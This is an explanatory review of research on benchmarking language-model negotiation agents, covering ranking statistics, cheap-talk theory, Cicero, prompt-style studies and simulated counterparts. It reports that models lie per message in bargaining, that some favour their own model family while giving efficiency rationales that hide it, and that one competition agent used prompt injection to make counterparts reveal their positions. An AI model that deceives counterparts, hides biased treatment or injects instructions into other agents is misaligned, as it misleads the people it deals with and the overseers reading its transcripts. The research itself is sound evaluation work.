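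Every model met each of the other 12 six times in each role, so each model negotiated 144 times per scenario. The researchers balanced who spoke first. They ran everything a second time with a "harness", extra steps in which the model privately notes what the other side seems to want and plans its next message. They collected over 25,000 transcripts between models and 167 sessions involving students.

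### How the ranking model works

A simple league table would mix skill with the luck of the draw. Zhu and colleagues instead fit a statistical model to all the results at once. It extends the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates players' strengths from wins and losses, to surplus shares between 0 and 1. For a negotiation in scenario *s* between model *i* in role 1 and model *j* in role 2, it calculates

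*η* = (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ) + *γx* + *φ*ₛ

The terms are:

- *θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ, the difference in skill between the two models. Gemini 2.5 Flash serves as the zero point.
- *γx*, the effect of speaking first, where *x* is +1 if role 1 speaks first and −1 if role 2 does.
- *φ*ₛ, the built-in advantage of role 1 in that scenario.

The expected share for role 1 is *μ* = 1/(1 + e^(−*η*)), which is between 0 and 1 for any *η*. Actual shares vary around *μ* according to a Beta distribution, a bell-like or lopsided curve over the same range. Their variance is *μ*(1 − *μ*)/(1 + *κ*), so the larger the parameter *κ*, the more tightly the shares cluster around *μ*.

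As an example, take GPT-5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Service Quote, without the harness. Their estimated skills are 0.460 and −0.444, *γ* is −0.158, *φ* is 0.477 and *κ* is 15.05. If GPT-5 has role 1 and speaks first, then

*η* = 0.460 + 0.444 − 0.158 + 0.477 = 1.223

and its expected share is about 77%, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If the two models swap roles and GPT-5 still speaks first, its expected share falls to about 57%.

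Swapping roles moves *η* by 0.954 (twice 0.477), slightly more than the 0.904 skill gap between GPT-5, which ranked first in this scenario, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ranked twelfth. Two equally skilled models would split the surplus about 62–38 because of their roles alone. Speaking first was a slight disadvantage here, leaving the first speaker about 4 points below an even split.

The researchers tested the model on results they had not used to fit it. Its predictions missed the actual share by 13.8 percentage points on average. The average miss was 15.9 points without the terms for role and speaking order, and 16.9 with Elo ratings, which are used in chess. Elo ratings also depend on the order the games are processed in, because they update after every game.

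### What a single skill number assumes

The formula gives each model one number and subtracts one model's number from the other's, which assumes that the relationship effect is zero and that skill is transitive. If A is expected to get 60% of the surplus from B, and B 60% from C, in evenly balanced conditions, then the formula implies that A should get about 69% from C. It can't represent an agent that exploits one counterpart and fails with another, as Tough does. Some of the 13.8-point error is luck, but some of it may come from particular pairings.

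The overall ranking also assumes that a model is equally skilled in every scenario. When Zhu and colleagues fitted the scenarios separately, the order changed a great deal. These are the ranks of seven of the 13 models without the harness:

| Model | Overall | Service Quote | Hire Talent | IP License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 5 |
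| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| o4-mini-high | 12 | 8 | 13 | 13 |

Many neighbouring ranks could swap by chance. In the overall ranking, the margins of error for third to ninth place overlap heavily. But chance can't explain why Claude Opus 4.5 was clearly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash in Hire Talent and clearly worse in Service Quote.

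Its eighth place overall is partly due to how the scenarios are combined. Shares in Hire Talent varied widely (*κ* was 2.3, compared with 10.8 and 11.9 in the other two scenarios), so the statistical fit gives each Hire Talent result much less weight. This weighting makes sense if all three scenarios measure the same skill. A company that wants an agent for recruitment would learn more from the Hire Talent column than from the overall ranking.

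The skill number does not account for failed talks or the size of the joint surplus, both of which matter to users. Deal rates without the harness ranged from 78.9% for ERNIE 4.5 to 96.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. An agent that takes a larger share of a smaller surplus can rank above one that earns more.

The harness, the software around the model, also changed the order. In the two multi-issue scenarios combined, it moved ERNIE 4.5 from twelfth to seventh and Claude Opus 4.5 from first to fourth, so a rank reflects both the model and its harness.

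A general skill score can still be meaningful despite these effects. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) covers more than 5,000 games and over 30 models, and measures each model's general capability partly by its LMArena rating, which comes from people's votes on chatbot answers. More capable agents increased the joint surplus and also took more from weaker ones, though the strength of the effect depended on the game. Because the LMArena rating isn't based on bargaining, this result is good evidence that negotiation scores partly reflect something general.

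### Results against students

The students took part at the end of their negotiation course. In the first study, 23 pairs of students negotiated SnyderMed, a job-offer exercise much like Hire Talent, and achieved 87.4% of the possible joint surplus on average. Pairs of copies of GPT-5 (96.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (95.3%) and Grok 4 (94.3%) did significantly better. Six models did significantly worse, including both Claude models. With the harness, five models beat the students and none did significantly worse.

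In the other two studies, students negotiated with GPT-5. One was a price negotiation over a small property called Main Street, with 89 sessions. In a balanced set of 68 of them, GPT-5 got 60.3% of the surplus. Zhu and colleagues attribute its larger share mainly to the model's ability to claim value. But GPT-5 was always the buyer, and in Service Quote, also a price negotiation, the better role alone was worth about 62% of the surplus. Main Street may not favour the buyer, but the researchers can't separate skill from position without swapping the roles.

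The Hire Talent study randomly assigned roles to GPT-5, which used the harness, and students who had just received coaching on multi-issue negotiation. In a balanced set of 40 sessions, the students got 53.8% and GPT-5 got 46.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few sessions and such variable results, the study could have missed a real advantage for either side. Still, the result suggests that GPT-5's lead in Main Street doesn't carry over to every kind of negotiation.

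### Lie rates

Zhu and colleagues also had a language model count the lies in each message, without telling it which model had written the message, and checked its judgements against those of other models and human annotators. Without the harness, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.40 lies per message, GPT-5.2 0.34, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.32, GPT-5 0.23 and Grok 4 0.11.

These figures depend on the scenario as much as the skill estimates do. o4-mini-high told 0.06 lies per message in the multi-issue scenarios and 0.47 in Service Quote, the price negotiation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told 0.23 and 0.50. The researchers suggest that haggling over a price invites bluffing because claims about costs and rival quotes are hard to check. Gemini 3 Pro lied less in Service Quote, at 0.24 lies per message compared with 0.48, and ranked fourth most honest of the 13 models there after ranking last in the multi-issue scenarios.

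Across 3,270 multi-issue deals, telling one more lie per message than the other side was associated with getting an extra 3.2 percentage points of the surplus. That is a small gain for a large difference in lying, and lying may not have caused it, since an agent that lies more in a negotiation may also bargain harder in other ways.

### Regret and equilibrium

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a contest between programs that predates large language models, ranked entrants by averaging their results over opponents and negotiation domains. Averaging evens out lucky draws, but, as in the invented game, an agent can still rank higher because the pool happens to contain many opponents it can exploit.

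Another approach uses game theory. Suppose many users each choose an agent to negotiate for them. A researcher estimates the average payoff of every pairing by simulation and treats the resulting table as a game, called a meta-game, in which each user's only move is to choose an agent. An equilibrium is a mix of agents in which no user would gain by switching to another. An agent's regret is the payoff a user gives up by choosing it instead of the agent that does best against that mix.

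In the invented game, everyone choosing Fair is an equilibrium. At that equilibrium, Fair and Flexible each earn 5 and have zero regret, while Tough earns nothing and has a regret of 5. Adding copies of Flexible to the available agents doesn't change these figures, because the opponents' weights now come from what users would choose.

There is also an equilibrium with 60% Tough and 40% Flexible. Both earn 3.2 on average (Tough gets 0.4 × 8, and Flexible gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5). Fair earns 2, so it now has a regret of 1.2. The ranking therefore depends on which equilibrium the researcher considers, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one users would reach.

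Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues applied this method in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025). Nine language model variants, along with trained and hand-written programs, divided items worth different amounts to each side. The researchers measured regret, the total value of the deals, and whether either side would have preferred the other's items. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o achieved the best balance of total value and fairness and were the hardest to exploit.

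One of the hand-written programs followed a rigid strategy called Tough, which exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. A pool of only language models could easily have missed these weaknesses, since perhaps none of them would play so stubbornly. The models are now old, and current ones may resist such a strategy, but a ranking among polite opponents still doesn't show how an agent will do against a program designed to exploit it. More strategic advice in the prompt reduced blatant mistakes, so the weaknesses came partly from the instructions.

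### A benchmark that others tried to reproduce

A result is even harder to credit to one agent when more than two parties negotiate. In 2024, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced a six-party test based on Scoreable Games, a format for teaching negotiation. The parties discuss five issues, such as how tall a tower should be. Each party has a private scoring sheet worth up to 100 points and a minimum score it needs. After 24 rounds of proposals, the lead party makes a final offer. The offer succeeds if at least five parties reach their minimum, including the lead party and one other that holds a veto.

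In *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2025) repeated and extended the benchmark's experiments. They confirmed that agents told to be greedy or to sabotage the talks make the group's results worse, but concluded that the evidence doesn't support using the benchmark to compare models objectively.

The benchmark has five games, but outside the basic game, the original study reported results only for GPT-4. When Pollo and colleagues ran Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o mini on all five, the models' relative performance varied from game to game. All five games concern construction projects, which limits their variety.

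**Prompt configuration.** The original researchers ran an ablation study, removing parts of the prompt to see the effect. They tried only some of the possible combinations and did not publish the altered prompts. The reproduction used newly written prompts and covered the full range of combinations on two models. Results varied with the configuration, so a comparison under one prompt may be unfair to a model that would do better under another.

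**Leakage detection.** Agents must keep their scores secret, and the original study used GPT-4 to judge whether they had revealed them. Each agent had to mark its public answer with special tags. If it forgot them, the program sent the agent's private notes to everyone. Most reported leaks in the reproduction's runs came from this fault, so formatting errors made a model look bad at keeping secrets. GPT-4 followed the format, so the fault matters mainly for comparisons with weaker models.

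If the lead party made no readable final offer, the scoring program used its last readable one. The program also gave the lead party a 10-point bonus in every game by lowering its minimum, although the agents had been told that the bonus applied only to unanimous deals. Both faults raised the success rate.

Chance adds to the ambiguity. The main measure is the percentage of successes in 20 games, so a model that succeeds half the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 30% to 70%. The reproduction used small models and compressed versions of the larger open ones, so it can't show that the strongest models would also change rank from game to game, though PieArena's scenario rankings suggest they might.

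### Models that favour their own family

An agent may treat counterparts differently depending on their model family, although cross-play comparisons are usually based on the assumption that it treats them all alike. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (November 2026) tested a closely related question by putting five models in seven settings where one agent could help, comfort or protect another. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more often for models of their own family, while Grok 4.3 treated other Grok models worse. Averaged over the settings, the gaps between own-family and other-family counterparts were as large as 13 percentage points.

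To find the cause, the researchers varied the counterpart's label separately from the model behind it. In a procurement task, only the label had a significant effect. Claude Opus 4.8 gave resources 51% of the time to GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time to a real Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5.

Few of these settings involved bargaining, so any effect on negotiation scores is an inference. If the favouritism carries over to bargaining, two copies that know they are the same model may concede more readily, which would raise their deal rate in self-play. A developer could then mistake favouritism for skill at reaching agreement. Cross-play scores could also shift, since a Claude agent might be an easier counterpart for another Claude than for a GPT model. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender's agent that offers less credit to customers who use a different company's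 model.

Reading the transcripts may not reveal the bias. When Claude gave resources to a counterpart labelled as Claude, it usually described this as maximising efficiency, and when it kept them from others, it usually said it needed to focus on its own task. Because the bias depended on the label, evaluators may be able to avoid most of it by hiding the counterpart's identity. To measure it, they could run the same pairing with a true label, a false label and no label, and compare the terms.

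## Testing whether the words change the outcome

In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, o3 sold well by opening at a high price and conceding in large steps. It also chatted with the buyers, who may have responded to its arguments or only to its prices. The score would be the same either way. To find out whether the words mattered, a researcher has to change them, keep everything else the same and see whether the outcome changes.

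### When costless words can carry information

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, commits nobody to anything and makes a claim that the other side can't check. A buyer who writes "my limit is $100" is using cheap talk. A binding offer of $100 is not cheap talk, because the buyer has to pay if the seller accepts.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use the example of a job applicant, Sally, to explain when such messages are believable. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and her employer has a demanding job and an easy one. If she would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

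*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed the cases in between. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The employer wants the job's difficulty to match her ability, and Sally wants it to be higher than her ability by *b* = 0.1. Each loses the square of the difference between the job's actual difficulty and the difficulty they want.

Sally can't credibly state her exact ability, because she would always add 0.1, but a vaguer claim can be credible. Suppose she reports only whether her ability is below or above 0.3, and the employer gives her a job in the middle of that range, at 0.15 or 0.65. If her ability is exactly 0.3, she wants a job at 0.4, which is equally far from both. With less ability she prefers the easier job, and with more she prefers the harder one, so she has no reason to lie. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4*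 of an MIT course that each range in this example must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the lower range vanishes and Sally's words carry no information.

There is also always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message, so the speaker has no reason to make the messages informative. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in the strictly competitive version of Deal or No Deal, talking cannot improve on this equilibrium.

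*Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that talk can affect the outcome of haggling over a price, even though a buyer always wants the seller to think its limit is low. One possible reason is that parties care about closing the deal as well as about the price. An eager seller may be willing to reveal its eagerness because it will accept a lower price for a better chance of a sale. A patient seller won't imitate it, because it would lose more from the lower price than it would gain from a faster sale.

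In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) studied millions of online bargaining interactions and found that items listed at multiples of $100 got offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round numbers to signal that they will cut the price to sell faster.

Talk can carry more information when the parties have several things to discuss. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods, and the buyer will take at most one. The seller wants to sell either one, so the buyer learns nothing from praise for both. But the seller gains nothing by lying about which is better, so the buyer can believe that comparison, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. In a negotiation over several issues, a party's statement about which issue matters most to it may be credible for a similar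 reason, even when a statement about its limit is not.

These results assume that people lie whenever they benefit from it. Farrell and Rabin mention an experiment by Valley and colleagues in which people who could talk realised more of the joint surplus than the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem allows. Farrell and Rabin take this as a sign that some people tell the truth despite having reasons to lie. Language models may do so too, so we can't tell from theory alone whether their words change the outcome.

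### Messages that predict actions without influencing anyone

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish two requirements for communication, positive signalling and positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and positive listening if the messages it receives change what it does. They found that most measures then in use detected only signalling.

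In their experiment, two small neural networks played a game whose payoffs changed every round. Both could see the payoffs, and they exchanged symbols before choosing their actions at the same time. The researchers measured how much an agent's message revealed about its own next action:

*SC* = Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) log [*p*(*a*, *m*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*m*))]

Here *p*(*a*, *m*) is how often action *a* and message *m* occur together, and the sum covers every combination. *SC*, or speaker consistency, is zero when the message gives no information about the action.

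In games with two actions per player, *SC* was 0.202, so the agents seemed to be announcing their moves. The researchers then trained new agents and replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. *SC* was still 0.198, although these agents could not have influenced each other. When the researchers varied the messages sent to the original agents, the receiving agent's choice hardly changed in 89.3% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight.

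The correlation arose because each agent used the same internal features to choose its action and its message. To choose an action, the network had to sort situations by which action suited them, and the messages reflected this sorting. Even agents whose message component received no training had an *SC* of 0.171, while agents with separate networks for actions and messages had 0.028. The listeners had little need for the messages because they could already predict the other agent's move from the payoffs.

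The same problem can arise with language models, since the reasoning that produces an offer can also produce the text around it. An agent that has decided to hold out will probably write firm messages and may also get better prices. Firm wording will then correlate with good prices in the transcripts, even if the counterpart responds only to the numbers.

### Removing, replacing and rewording messages

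The simplest way to test whether agents listen to each other is to remove the channel they use to communicate. If agents trained with a channel do better than agents trained without one, they must be using it. Switching the channel off after training is less reliable because, as Lowe and colleagues warn, a neural network may fail simply because it isn't used to receiving no messages, even if the messages contained nothing useful. With language models, deleting the text of an ordinary chat also deletes the offers, so the agents need a separate way to make them, like the binding commands in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament.

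A researcher can also replace each message with one from another negotiation, so that the counterpart still receives a familiar kind of text but one unrelated to the current deal. If the results stay the same, the content of the original messages probably didn't matter. A fall in the score is harder to interpret. If an agent offers $80 while the replacement message mentions $120, the mismatch may confuse the counterpart, which would lower the score even if the original messages had been useless.

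The most direct test of persuasion holds the offers fixed and varies the wording. For example, a researcher can stop a negotiation just before an offer of $80, then send that offer with a friendly message, a curt one or none. Running the counterpart many times on each version shows whether the wording changes how often it accepts or what it offers in return. But this measures only one reply. If the negotiation continues freely, the later offers will differ too, and the final price will reflect both the words and the offers.

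### Selfish and prosocial agents with the same channel

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou et al., 2018) varied the communication channel to test whether agents could develop a language by bargaining. The agents were small neural networks that divided peppers, cherries and strawberries in a game adapted from Deal or No Deal. Instead of English, they used arbitrary symbols that had to acquire meaning as they bargained. Selfish agents earned their own points, while prosocial agents earned the pair's combined total.

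The researchers trained each type of agent under four conditions, in which the agents could see each other's proposed divisions, exchange strings of symbols, do both or do neither. The symbols were cheap talk, because the payoff depended only on the proposals, even when the other agent couldn't see them. The table shows the joint score as a share of the maximum in three of the conditions.

| Agents | No channel | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
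|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| Prosocial | 95% | 99% | 92% |

The symbols did not help selfish agents, which mostly repeated a single one, but prosocial agents did use them. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to recover each agent's private values from the messages. With no information, it would be right 20% of the time. For selfish pairs, it did barely better, at 21% and 25% for the two agents. For prosocial pairs, it was right 26% of the time for the agent that moved first and 81% for the one that moved second. The second agent had become the speaker, and the first used that information to propose a good division.

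The classifier detects only signalling. Prosocial agents' score rose from 95% to 99% when they had the symbols, which is the evidence that they also listened. The gain was small because they already did so well without talking.

Cao and colleagues conclude that language needs cooperation to emerge. They cite Crawford and Sobel as showing that we should expect no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. In Crawford and Sobel's theory, however, Sally can still convey something useful when her interests differ moderately from her employer's. The selfish agents also had something to gain from trading, so informative talk may have been possible, and training may have failed to find it. Training did miss opportunities elsewhere, as prosocial agents with both channels did worse than those with symbols alone. Cao and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in optimisation.

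Language models share a language with their counterparts, so they don't have to invent one, but their counterparts may still not believe what they say.

### Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe before the First World War, in which seven players compete for 34 territories called supply centres. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs and then submit their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, so players need allies, but they can break any promise. Their negotiation is therefore what game theorists call cheap talk, between players whose interests partly overlap.

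In 2022, a team at Meta (formerly Facebook) that included Mike Lewis of *Deal or No Deal?* built an agent called Cicero to play the game with people. As Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Cicero decides on its moves before it writes anything:

1. A planning module predicts what every player will do, based on the board and on Cicero's conversations.
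2. The module chooses a move for Cicero. For the player it is talking to, it picks a plausible move that would help Cicero.
3. A language model, trained on messages from 40,408 human games, writes a message that fits those planned moves.
4. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would probably hurt Cicero's position.

Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message. Its design extends an approach that He and colleagues had used for haggling, which separates choosing a move from putting it into words.

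Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who were not specifically told that an AI was playing. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

This is strong evidence that Cicero played well. But Cicero used both its planner and its messages in every game, so the score can't show how much each contributed. A separate test of the messages by Bakhtin and colleagues provides evidence of positive signalling. Experts judged 93% of the messages consistent with Cicero's planned moves, compared with 83% for a version that knew the state of the game but not the plan.

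The paper also gives an example of Cicero responding to another player's messages. Playing France, Cicero proposed a truce to England. It withdrew its fleet when England agreed and attacked when England replied with hostility. The example doesn't show whether Cicero's own messages changed what people did.

### How much Cicero's messages contributed

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested this in two ways. They first ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven countries. In each game, only three copies, chosen at random, could send messages. In a third of the games these three used ordinary language, and in another third only messages about moves got through. In the final third, the researchers replaced each message with a random one from an old game between humans.

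The content of the messages made little difference. The best condition, in which only messages about moves got through, yielded 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. But copies of Cicero all use the same planner, so they may anticipate each other without talking, much as Lowe and colleagues' agents could predict each other's moves from the payoffs. Messages might matter more with people, who are less predictable.

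The researchers then ran 24 games with 69 human players, who knew that at least one opponent was an AI. Cicero won 20 of the games. It filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. It still had a clear advantage, averaging more supply centres than people did with every country.

To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned moves before the talks and their actual moves afterward. A suggestion counted as successful if the receiver made the suggested move and hadn't already planned to. The table also shows broken commitments, which are moves that a player promised but didn't make.

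| Sender and receiver | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. They also thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of those from people, although Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did. The commitment figures are rough, because only about half of the cases the automatic detector flagged were real. The detector was more accurate for persuasion, where 81% of flagged cases were real.

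The difference in persuasion may not be due to Cicero's wording. The players could usually identify the AI by the end of a game, so they may have rejected its suggestions because they distrusted it. In the 2022 league, by contrast, hardly anyone suspected that they were playing against an AI. The measure also has no control group, and some players would have changed their plans anyway or changed them because of something a third player told them.

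Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero relies on strategy, and games between copies of Cicero support this. The evidence from games with people is weaker, because the researchers never had Cicero play people without sending messages or while sending random ones. Its messages might have helped without changing anyone's plans, for example by reassuring a neighbour who already intended to leave it alone. Cicero's language model had only 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so its results don't show how persuasive current models are.

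### Warm and dominant prompts

The MIT negotiation competition seems to show that the way an agent talks matters a great deal. In March 2025, Vaccaro and colleagues published an analysis of about 120,000 negotiations between agents using prompts written by 253 entrants. The agents negotiated over the price of a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer. They all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came from the prompts.

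Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and sympathetic) and for dominance (being assertive and competitive). The researchers then estimated

*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × warmth + *β*₂ × dominance + *ε*

where *Y* is a result such as the points an agent earned, and *ε* is whatever the two ratings don't explain. For the deal rate, they used a similar formula suited to yes-or-no results.

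Warm agents reached more deals in both single-issue and multi-issue negotiations. In the multi-issue ones, they also earned more points overall, and their counterparts rated the experience more highly. In completed deals alone, however, warm agents earned less than others. Dominant agents earned more in these deals, but the joint surplus was smaller.

The transcripts fit these ratings. Agents with warm prompts expressed gratitude much more often (a correlation of 0.67), and agents with dominant prompts hedged less and asked more direct questions. But this is positive signalling. A prompt that asks for empathy can change an agent's offers as well as its tone, and an agent that concedes more will close more deals on worse terms, as the warm agents did. Nobody assigned warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have given better strategic advice.

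The agent with the best combined results was instructed to analyse its own role, limits and priorities, and those of its counterpart, before negotiating. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile or higher for its own share, the joint surplus and its counterparts' satisfaction. These results, too, could easily come from better offers rather than better wording. Instructions about style don't always have much effect. In Project Deal, where agents traded on behalf of real people, telling the agents to be aggressive made little difference.

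In one case the text itself does seem to have changed what counterparts did. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, putting text in a message that the receiving model treats as an instruction. Other agents then revealed their bargaining positions. This exploits a security flaw in the counterpart, and the researchers note that such tactics wouldn't work on people. The agent's counterparts rated it among the worst 4% in the competition.

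### Structured messages and free chat

If free conversation helps agents agree, they should do worse when they can send only fixed types of message. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) compared free chat with a protocol limited to offers, counteroffers, acceptances and rejections. In a third condition, a program also checked each message against the rules before delivering it. The study ran 30 trials per condition with each of two models.

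With the structured protocol, both models reached agreement every time. With free chat, one model failed in one of 30 trials (about 97% agreement) and the other in two (93.3%). Differences this small could easily be chance. Much of the far larger gap in an earlier analysis came from software that failed to recognise agreements in ordinary text. An evaluator who hadn't checked the transcripts would have mistaken this scoring error for a weakness in communication.

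There was no evidence in the experiment that free chat helped these agents agree, but deal rates were so close to 100% that they had little room to rise. Free chat is more likely to help when agents negotiate over several issues and have to discover each other's priorities. In those negotiations, joint surplus would be a better measure than the deal rate.

### Persuasion between current agents

In December 2026, Salesforce published three studies of persuasion and bargaining between agents. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them came close to holding the offer fixed. A seller agent tried to switch a buyer agent from its preferred choice to another, such as from a BMW to a Tesla. It made the same pitch in text alone, with a description of an image added, or with the image itself. Across 450 scenarios and six models, images made sales pitches about 17%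 more effective. Because the pitch was otherwise the same, this is good evidence that presentation can change an agent's choice. But the effect came from images, and the agents were choosing a product, not bargaining over terms.

Another of the studies shows that agents can be persuaded without saying so. In 4,400 simulations of social networks with 18 to 42 members, a single persuasive agent could shift the views of a whole network. Fewer than 0.2% of the agents' messages admitted to a change of mind, but the researchers' probes showed that the agents' underlying choices had changed. Lowe and colleagues found the opposite problem, messages that looked influential but weren't. Evaluators therefore can't measure persuasion by counting how often agents say they were convinced.

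An agent can also take in information without using it well. In the third study, buyers and sellers negotiated ten features of a car purchase, such as its price, warranty and delivery date. Agents with explicit information about the other side's priorities identified them with over 70% accuracy, but they didn't trade concessions effectively. When sellers learned the buyer's priorities, they got worse results, and failed deals rose from 13% to 22%. In tests with simulated counterparts, there was a similar loss of surplus when the counterpart gave informative cues.

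### Reconciling the results

The Cicero study and the MIT competition changed different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on how much words matter. Wongkamjan and colleagues altered the messages and left the planner alone, while the competition's entrants altered the prompts, which affect both messages and offers. The models receiving the messages also differed. Cicero calculates the value of each move separately from the conversation, while GPT-4o-mini processes the offer and the pleasantries as a single text, so a friendly tone may have influenced GPT-4o-mini more.

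A crossed experiment could show which explanation is right. One model would choose the offers and a second would write the messages. Each would get either a warm or a dominant prompt, giving four combinations of offers and wording. The second model would see the offer but couldn't change it or hint at better terms.

Suppose agents close 80% of deals when their offers and wording are both warm, and 60% when both are dominant. If dominant offers with warm wording also close about 60%, and warm offers with dominant wording close about 80%, the difference comes from the concessions. If those two results are reversed, it comes from the wording. If both mixed combinations close 60%, warmth helps only when the offers and the wording are both warm.

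The experiment should also include human counterparts, since the 2017 agents reached far fewer deals with people than with a program.

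## Simulated counterparts that show where an agent fails

TERMS-Bench, a test Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, uses fixed formulas to decide whether the counterpart accepts, leaves or names a new price. A language model, GPT-5.2, then puts the decision into words. Because the researchers know the formulas and the private facts that go into them, they can look for the point where an agent went wrong.

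### One round, step by step

Each negotiation is over the price of a single item and lasts up to ten rounds. The counterpart has a hidden reservation value (its limit), urgency (between 0 and 1) and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The agent sees only the counterpart's prices and messages. In each round, the agent returns a decision, a price, a message and its current estimates of the three hidden attributes.

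Suppose prices can run from $0 to $100 and the agent is a buyer with a limit of $65. The simulated seller has a limit of $40, an urgency of 0.5 and a neutral stance. The agent has offered $44, $46 and $48, and the seller last asked for $70. In round four, the agent offers $50.

The seller never accepts a price below its limit. Otherwise, it accepts with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*)), where *g* = 6*m* + *u* − 2*t* + *h*

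Here *m* is 0.10, the amount by which the offer exceeds the seller's limit, as a fraction of the price range. The seller's urgency, *u*, is 0.5, and *t*, a measure of the time left, is 1 − √(4/10), or 0.37. *h* depends on the agent's recent offers and is close to zero for this seller. So *g* is about 0.36, and the seller accepts 59% of the time.

An offer of $41 in the same round would have had a 46% chance of being accepted. That offer is worth more to the buyer on average, since 46% of a $24 surplus is about $11, while 59% of a $15 surplus is about $9. A buyer who knew the seller's limit would therefore offer much less than $50, and would have several more rounds to try again if the seller refused.

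If the seller doesn't accept, it may walk away, but only from round five onwards and only if the offer is below its limit. An offer of $30 in round five would make it leave 18% of the time.

If the seller stays, it lowers its price by a fraction *λ* of the distance to its limit:

*λ* = 0.12 + 0.28*u* − *c* × (agent's recent concessions) + *s*

The agent has been conceding $2 a round, or 0.02 of the price range. For a neutral seller, *c* is 0.5 and *s* is 0, so *λ* is 0.25. The seller comes down from $70 to $62.50, plus or minus a small random amount.

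An aggressive seller has a *c* of 1.0 and an *s* of −0.10, so it would come down only to $65.80. If the buyer had been raising its offers by $10 a round, the aggressive seller would have come down only to $68.20. Under these formulas, the seller concedes less to a buyer that concedes quickly, and this effect is strongest when the seller is aggressive.

Finally, the simulator picks a tone (positive, neutral or negative) and a posture (conceding, holding or pressing). GPT-5.2 then writes a short message that matches both but can't change the price.

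### Three regimes and six families

The negotiations fall into three groups, which the paper calls regimes:

- **Overlap.** A zone of possible agreement (ZOPA) exists, and the agent has to get as much of the surplus as it can.
- **Urgency shift.** The price limits are the same as in the overlap regime, but the counterpart tends to be in more of a hurry, which a good negotiator could exploit.
- **No deal.** The seller's limit is above the buyer's, so the agent should leave without an agreement.

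The counterparts also come in six families, which use the same formulas with different settings. The agent isn't told which family it faces.

| Family | Reaction to the agent's recent offers | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mild | Informative about stance |
| Taciturn | Mild | Always neutral and noncommittal |
| Expressive | Strong | Informative about stance |
| Strategic | Strong | Always neutral and noncommittal |
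| Stochastic | Moderate, with very noisy prices | Weakly informative |
| Adversarial | Very strong; 80% have an aggressive stance | Always negative and pressing |

Each agent negotiates the same 1,800 scenarios, 100 for each combination of regime and family. In each set of 100, the agent is the buyer half the time and opens half the time.

### Nearly every deal, but not the best terms

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 language models and three simple programs. Each program follows a fixed-concession rule, giving up 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with every offer. The table shows a selection and covers the 1,200 negotiations in which a deal was possible. The surplus share counts a failed negotiation as zero.

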